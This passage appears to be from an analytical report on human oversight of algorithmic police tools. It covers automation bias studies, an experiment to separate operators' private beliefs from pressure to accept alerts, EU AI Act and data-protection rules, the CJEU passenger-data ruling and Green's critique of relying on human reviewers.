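The retired officers who received both text and pictures trusted the assistant more, rating it 61 on average on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other versions. But the 12 officers were spread over four versions, so the average of 61 comes from about three people. The larger group showed no such effect, though 12 people in it wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they just accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much effort.

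The most recent work with serving police is a small field study of SKALA, the North Rhine-Westphalia system. For *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (2025), Beer, Mindlin and colleagues visited three police departments early that year and watched four analysts evaluate the weekly forecasts. A few weeks later they gave the analysts a tool that answered set questions about why the model had flagged an area, such as which factors mattered most.

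The analysts generally liked it, but found many answers too "scientific". The factors were statistics, such as the number of offences within a given distance and period, or the shortest time between them. One analyst gave an example of an explanation they could understand: an area has few burglaries because its residents can't afford expensive watches. Another wanted to know why the model had *not* flagged a particular area.

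An explanation is most useful to an operator who wants to override an output when it includes a fact she can check. For example, a tool might show that the model would not have flagged an area if it had had two recent burglaries instead of three. An analyst who knows that one of the three was really property damage can then give a reason for rejecting the forecast. The tool in North Rhine-Westphalia could produce such explanations, called *counterfactuals*, but some of the analysts struggled with them even when they understood the wording.

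The story about watches would be easier to discuss with a colleague, but it would be misleading if the model had not used people's incomes, because the analyst would be disputing something that played no part in the forecast. The field study had a similar problem because the researchers had no access to SKALA's own model. They trained a substitute on its past results, using 10 of 120 variables, and in some regions the substitute found only a quarter of the risk areas. It was good enough to get the analysts talking, but they could not have safely used its answers to reject a real forecast.

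Beer and colleagues also noticed that the tool let analysts see how uncertain a forecast was. Normally, a forecast reaches them as a finished decision, without the incomplete information behind it. Seeing the uncertainty could make a forecast easier to reject. It might also make it less comfortable to accept, because an analyst who has seen weak grounds for a forecast can no longer claim that she had no reason to doubt it. Four interviews are too few to establish whether the tool would have these effects.

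These studies measured trust, choices and opinions. None counted how often an explanation let an officer write down a sound reason for rejecting an output, although this is what an operator with an unexplained doubt most needs. Researchers could measure this by giving operators some outputs based on a planted error, such as a basement theft recorded as an ordinary burglary, and asking colleagues to judge the operators' reasons for rejecting them.

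### Accountability for what?

Early experiments on automation bias suggest that some kinds of accountability make people less deferential to machines, even though burglary analysts accepted some doubtful alerts because they thought it was safer. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making people answer for other things, such as their speed, did not have this benefit.

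The result was less clear with professional pilots. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for how they used automated systems in a simulator, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may be that conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with machines.

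These results are compatible with what the burglary analysts said. Participants who must answer for accuracy can be blamed both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice, so they protect themselves best by checking it. If operators are blamed more for rejecting good advice than for following bad advice, their safest choice is to accept it. More accountability of this kind could lead them to accept more outputs without believing them. The flight experiments did not test this, because their participants had no reason to fear one error more than the other.

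### What the experiments leave out

The Dutch officers answered an anonymous survey, so nobody logged their choices under their names, no supervisor would question them later, and no suspect could escape because they chose the wrong road. They could reject a recommendation for any reason or none. This makes the survey a reasonable test of what officers believe about an output, but it leaves out the pressure to approve one. The retired officers were told that an imaginary intelligence chief would review their choices, but so was everyone else in the study, so the results can't show what difference a review makes. The scoring also took away as many points for a wrong answer as it gave for a right one.

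This could reconcile the survey with the interviews. An officer might distrust a forecast that contradicts his experience and say so in a questionnaire, but still accept it at work. This would also fit the behaviour of the patrol officers who ignored predictions when nobody was likely to notice.

Selten and colleagues recognise the gap and call for experiments in the field, where officers often work in small teams and under time pressure. They also cite a comparison of police forecasting in Amsterdam and Berlin by Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels. The Dutch officers treated the system as a "helping hand", while the German officers found it harder to depart from. Habits formed in a force that gives officers more freedom may therefore have influenced the answers in the Dutch survey. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University,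 likewise lists the organisation as a source of automation bias, along with the user and the technical design.

The lack of pressure is only one possible explanation. Automation bias mostly occurs with systems that have been reliable for a long time, and an officer who sees three recommendations from an unfamiliar program has had no chance to become complacent. The tasks also differ, because every street officer has some idea of how robbers escape, but few people have much experience of matching strangers' faces. And the Dutch officers were not very sure of their choices. Selten reports an average certainty between 44 and 62 in every group, on a scale up to 100, so the survey is a poor guide to what happens when a senior analyst is convinced that an alert is wrong.

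### How to separate belief from pressure

An experiment could test these explanations together if it recorded what operators believe separately from what they officially decide. The participants should be current burglary analysts, working on real cases from before their force had forecasting software. The researchers would know whether another burglary had followed each case, and no patrol prompted by a forecast could have affected that outcome.

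For each case, the analyst would privately estimate the chance of another burglary that week. She would then see the software's alert, give a second private estimate, and finally accept or reject the alert. Her supervisors would never see the estimates. The researchers would randomly assign the analysts to four groups:

| | No written reason needed | Written reason needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
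| Supervisor sees nothing | Group A | Group B |
| Supervisor receives a list of wrong rejections | Group C | Group D |

If the software changes what analysts believe, their second estimates should move towards its output in every group. If analysts have doubts they can't put into words, group B should accept more alerts than group A, even though nobody will hold the decisions against them. If analysts fear blame, group C should accept more alerts than group A when their private estimates are the same. Group D resembles the situation some of the German analysts described, and would show whether fear of blame and difficulty explaining doubts make each other worse.

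The next table shows why the private estimates matter. It uses invented results for two forces whose analysts accept three-quarters of alerts at work.

| | Estimate before the alert | Estimate after the alert | Accepted in group A | Accepted in group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force 1: analysts believe the software | 10% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| Force 2: analysts doubt it but feel pressure | 10% | 12% | 40% | 75% |

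The two forces would have identical logs, but training analysts to be more sceptical could help only the first.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those so far. The researchers would need about 385 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%. The Dutch survey had 294 decisions in total. Decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar, so the researchers would need more than 385 per group, but 100 analysts with 30 cases each would provide 750.

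Asking for an estimate first may also change behaviour, since people are often reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. The cadets gave an answer before seeing any advice, which may be one reason they changed it so rarely. Some analysts should therefore see the alert without giving an estimate first, so that the researchers can test whether the estimate matters.

Analysts might still not believe that a list from an experiment would affect their careers. A force could address this with a trial on live alerts. Analysts in randomly chosen units would have to give a reason for every decision, including acceptances, while those in other units would continue to give reasons only for rejections. It would be best to start with burglary, where a mistaken rejection means losing a patrol that might have prevented a break-in. A question about paperwork would not justify the risk to women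 of running the same trial with domestic violence scores.

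## Legal duties of human oversight

European law gives some police operators broad power to reject an algorithmic output, but it offers them much less help if they reject one based on experience and turn out to be wrong.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems, which include some police software. Article 14 covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its text as amended in July 2026. The *provider*, meaning whoever develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The overseers must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the output.

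That last clause doesn't require any particular kind of reason, so a gut feeling would be enough. But the duty concerns how the provider designs and supplies the system, and a button for rejecting alerts may largely satisfy it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the clause on automation bias as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight, but an analyst who already doubts an alert gains little from a reminder that people trust machines too much.

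According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the police force, as the *deployer*, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An operator's lawyer could argue that authority means little if using it endangers the operator's career, and that support includes protection for operators who reject an output in good faith and turn out to be wrong. This reading is reasonable, but the article doesn't state it and leaves forces free to organise oversight with their own resources.

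Article 26 also requires a force to ensure it uses the system according to the provider's instructions, which could work against the operator. The official PRECOBS documentation told operators to reject an alert only when they knew something that clearly contradicted it. If the manual for a high-risk system did the same, an operator who rejected an output based on experience would be departing from instructions that the force has a legal duty to follow. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that how closely a person followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. Few operators will want to be the test case, even though a court might decide that such a manual conflicts with Article 14.

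None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, shortly before they were due to take effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities. The same amendments weakened a training duty that has applied since February 2025. Organisations no longer have to take measures to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently well, but only to support the development of that understanding.

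Some police software will never be covered. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the high-risk class does not include every AI system in law enforcement. Annex III lists tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, but not forecasts of where burglaries will happen. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore probably not cover an analyst using PRECOBS. They should cover a Spanish officer using VioGén, if its weighted questionnaire counts as AI.

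### Two people to confirm a face match

One rule in Article 14 would help an operator who can't explain a doubt. Nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a facial recognition match made from a distance, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Under this rule, operators have to agree before they act on a match. An operator who thought a face looked wrong could withhold her confirmation without having to persuade her colleague. In the London trials, operators always had the person stopped when they disagreed, so one operator's doubt did not prevent a stop.

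A passage in the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people who make the check, and suggests that an automatic log of their separate checks could be enough of a record. Such a log would show two confirmations even if the second person had hardly looked at the pictures.

However, the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national parliament can therefore exempt all its police forces, though a force can't exempt itself. One practical reason to do so is that a suspect may be out of sight before a second person has looked at the match. But an operator in a hurry is more likely to miss a difference between two faces, so the exemption could remove the second check where it is most useful.

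### What counts as meaningful human involvement

European data law treats human oversight as a protection for the person affected by a decision. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restricts decisions that police make solely by automated means. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares it to the better-known rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act similarly forbids police to base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the result of a facial recognition search of recorded images.

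These rules raise the question of how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under the official GDPR guidance that Green reviews, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and reviewers should have the competence and authority to disagree. Some of the guidance says that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. By that standard, the 95% acceptance rate reported for VioGén looks suspicious, although officers may have accepted those outputs because they agreed with them. A police force worried about its acceptance rate might also encourage officers to make overrides they didn't think were right.

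Britain rewrote its version of the police rule in 2025, and the new sections took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define meaningful human involvement any further, but the government can make regulations on whether particular cases qualify.

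Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British police could not make a significant decision about someone by solely automated means unless the law required or authorised it, according to *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* from the data regulator, the ICO. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* describes new rules that allow such decisions in more circumstances, with safeguards. The police must inform the person, let them object and contest the decision, and have a human review it if they ask. The police can omit these steps when necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The older restriction still applies to decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, except that explicit consent can now also permit them.

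The British provisions cover only decisions with a legal or similarly serious adverse effect on somebody, so they probably do not cover a burglary alert that sends a patrol down a street. Where they do apply, an operator who doubts an output but accepts it would probably count as meaningfully involved, because she is competent, has the authority to reject the output, and gave it some thought. Her judgement made no difference to the result, but a regulator would discover this only by asking whether she believed she could safely have decided otherwise. The government could use its power to issue regulations to make that question part of the test.

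### Objective criteria for reviewing airline passengers

The Court of Justice of the European Union has described in more detail what a human reviewer should do. Its judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerns the passenger data that airlines hand over. In each EU country, a passenger information unit automatically compares these data with databases of wanted people and criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A member of staff then reviews each hit and decides whether to pass it on to the police or another authority.

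In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, the campaign group EDRi cites a European Commission finding that the automated analysis falsely identifies five out of six people it flags. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19*, the court still upheld the scheme, subject to a strict interpretation of the rules.

One of its conditions was that each unit must set clear and precise "objective review criteria", which staff should be able to use to verify whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminates. The rules must also lead to uniform practice, so that a traveller's treatment doesn't depend on who is on duty.

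The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, human review may become pointless and the traveller may be unable to challenge the result in court. The legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* points to a related passage where the court wanted people to be able to decide whether to sue "with full knowledge of the relevant facts". Travellers would find it hard to dispute a decision based on a reviewer's instinct rather than on a criterion.

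The ruling considerably helps a reviewer who wants to reject a hit. The unit must not pass a hit on if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, so she doesn't need to explain why the traveller seems harmless. In the burglary units, by contrast, an alert stood unless the analyst had a reason against it. If a traveller whose hit she rejected later turns out to be dangerous, the reviewer can also show that she applied the criteria, which should protect her better than a supervisor's assurance.

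The criteria are less helpful when a hit meets all of them and the reviewer still doubts it. Suppose that 200 hits satisfy every criterion and half of them are right. The reviewer feels, without being able to explain why, that the person is innocent in 40 of the 100 wrong cases and 10 of the 100 right ones. If she could act on that feeling, she would spare 40 innocent people further examination and let 10 suspects through. Given what those 10 might do, the court's demand for uniformity could be the better policy even though her feeling is usually right. Letting her act on it would seem much more worthwhile with burglary alerts, where the worst result is a missed patrol.

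The court still accepted that the authorities could draw on their experience of how suspects prepare for and take flights when setting the criteria for the automated search. They must also review those criteria regularly and use what they have learned to reduce false positives. The High Court took a similar view of "operational experience" in the Thompson case. In both rulings, experience counts when an institution has turned it into a criterion, so a reviewer who notices something useful has to describe it well enough for others to apply.

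With help, people can sometimes explain what a gut feeling is based on. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, asked four experienced call handlers at West Midlands Police to go through a memorable call step by step. One said that with experience you usually know within the first minute how urgent an emergency is and "tend to have a feeling for it". Another had immediately given a call the highest priority and, when asked why, mentioned shouting in the background, which anybody could check against a recording. The study did not test whether the handlers' judgements were right, and four people from one force are a small sample. But similar interviews with reviewers would be an easy way to find criteria that nobody has written down.

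The ruling covers passenger data only, so it does not oblige forces to set such criteria for burglary alerts, risk scores or face matches.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these laws assume that people with the authority to correct an algorithm are able to do so. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks this assumption is mostly false. He examined 41 laws, bills and official documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

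Green first objects that people oversee algorithms badly. They trust inaccurate recommendations and discount accurate ones, so their overrides usually make decisions worse. American judges often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Green adds that oversight is harder than the original task. A police force buys software because it expects it to forecast better than its officers, then asks those officers to spot the software's mistakes.

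His second objection is that oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame for it onto junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed the investigators, saying, "It wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." The force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although neither had made the decision to use the system and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

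The Detroit case also shows that accepting an output is not always the safe choice, since Detroit punished officers for relying on one. The German and English interviewees feared blame for dismissing a warning. An operator who knew of both could conclude that she will be blamed for whatever goes wrong, which would not make her more willing to use her judgement.

Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is strong, but it doesn't show that their oversight is useless. In the London facial recognition trials, one of his examples, operators judged matches credible about three times as often as the matches proved correct. But they also rejected more than a third of the matches, which probably spared some innocent people a stop. Green also acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and he does not want algorithms to run unsupervised.

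Incentives may also explain some of the bad overrides. A judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a crime, while hardly anyone notices when a harmless person is kept in jail. Judges who reject recommendations to release people may therefore be protecting themselves, as the burglary analysts did when they accepted doubtful alerts. If so, their decisions don't show that they are unable to assess the risk.

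If an algorithm leaves out something important, Green recommends fixing it or no longer using it. This is right when the omission is common, as with basement thefts that appear in the data as ordinary burglaries. It doesn't deal with rare facts, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, because designers can't list them all in advance.

The AI Act partly answers the second objection. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as summarized by the law firm Cuatrecasas, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A vendor therefore can't avoid the Act's other requirements by adding a reviewer. Data law is more vulnerable to Green's criticism, because its rules on automated decisions don't apply when a human is sufficiently involved. Some of his concerns are not about operators. If a system expands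 surveillance unjustly, a skilled reviewer who corrects its errors only makes the system easier to defend.

### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes that public bodies be required to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. A public body would have to explain in a written report why an algorithm suits the decision, and show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that people could provide that oversight. Developers would first run experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green bases the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

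Under Green's approach, the Dutch police would have had to find out whether intelligence officers could interpret the CAS map before asking them to explain it. The British government has proposed independent tests of whether facial recognition software is biased, and Green's approach would also test the people who operate it.

But an experiment before deployment may miss the pressure that operators feel at work, so a system could pass the test even if operators would rarely challenge it in the station. Green recognises that behaviour changes over time and asks agencies to keep monitoring it. A trial in which analysts' decisions were recorded under their names, but did not yet direct patrols, would be closer to normal working conditions.

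A police chief might also object that nobody demands such evidence for unaided judgement. Officers in Greater Manchester graded domestic abuse cases for years with almost no ability to identify the dangerous ones. Requiring evidence only for new tools could cause delays that also harm victims. Green replies that a body that rejects an algorithm can look for other reforms instead of keeping the status quo. The fairest arrangement would test officers alone, the algorithm alone and the two together on the same cases.

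### Recording overrides and protecting the people who make them

A force could make some smaller changes without waiting for legislation, starting with logging every override and what happened afterwards. Article 26 will require forces that control the logs generated by a high-risk system to keep them for at least six months. Six months is too short for a tool like HART, which forecast offending over two years, and a log of decisions doesn't include their outcomes. The studies of burglary alerts and face matches described earlier don't report any follow-up of rejected alerts or matches. Green suggests using such records to check whether officers override more often for one racial group than for another, which doesn't require data on outcomes.

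When Durham compared its custody officers' forecasts with HART's, it recorded the officers' views before the output. It was measuring accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether officers are more willing to stand by a forecast they have written down. Green cites laboratory experiments in which people used an algorithm better after making a preliminary decision. Recording the officer's view first suits risk scores and burglary forecasts better than live facial recognition, where the operator has no reason to compare two faces until the software issues an alert.

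If operators had to give reasons for accepting an output as well as for rejecting it, accepting would no longer involve less paperwork. The force that made its PRECOBS operators discuss every alert with a colleague came close to this, but Egbert and Leese don't report whether it changed the decisions. Allegheny County did the opposite by requiring a supervisor's approval to depart from the highest scores, and its staff still sometimes departed from them. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers have yet to evaluate properly.

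If writing reasons for every decision would take too long, a force could ask for them for a random sample of alerts, which it should choose before the operator decides. Suppose she accepts 80 alerts in 100 and rejects 20. If she must explain all the rejections and a quarter of the acceptances, she writes 40 explanations, but she is still four times as likely to have to explain a rejection as an acceptance. If the computer picks 40 of the 100 alerts at random in advance, she writes the same number of explanations and can't avoid any by accepting.

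None of this removes the fear of being blamed. In the earlier burglary example, the operator accepted poor alerts because a missed burglary would be far worse for her than a wasted patrol. To raise her threshold to the force's one in six, the force would have to cut the blame for a missed burglary from 20 units to 2.5. Alternatively, it could raise her penalty for a wasted patrol from 0.5 to 4 by reviewing wasted patrols as seriously as missed burglaries, but this would make her more anxious about every decision.

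Reducing the blame operators face for rejecting an output seems kinder, but it would take more than the encouragement senior officers gave PRECOBS operators. Egbert and Leese describe no written guarantee. A force could promise not to discipline operators for rejecting an output if they had looked at the available information and recorded their honest view at the time, even if that view was only "this doesn't look like a series". To be credible, the promise would have to bind whoever investigates after a burglary.

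The guarantee should not cover an officer who never opened the file, or one whose rejections are based on race or a grudge, and the force would need the override log to detect either. Nor should it let an officer lower a domestic violence score on a feeling, since the woman would be the one harmed if he were wrong. A force can't make promises on behalf of a court, but most rejected burglary alerts will never reach one, and in those cases the force decides how to treat an analyst whose reasonable judgement turned out to be wrong.
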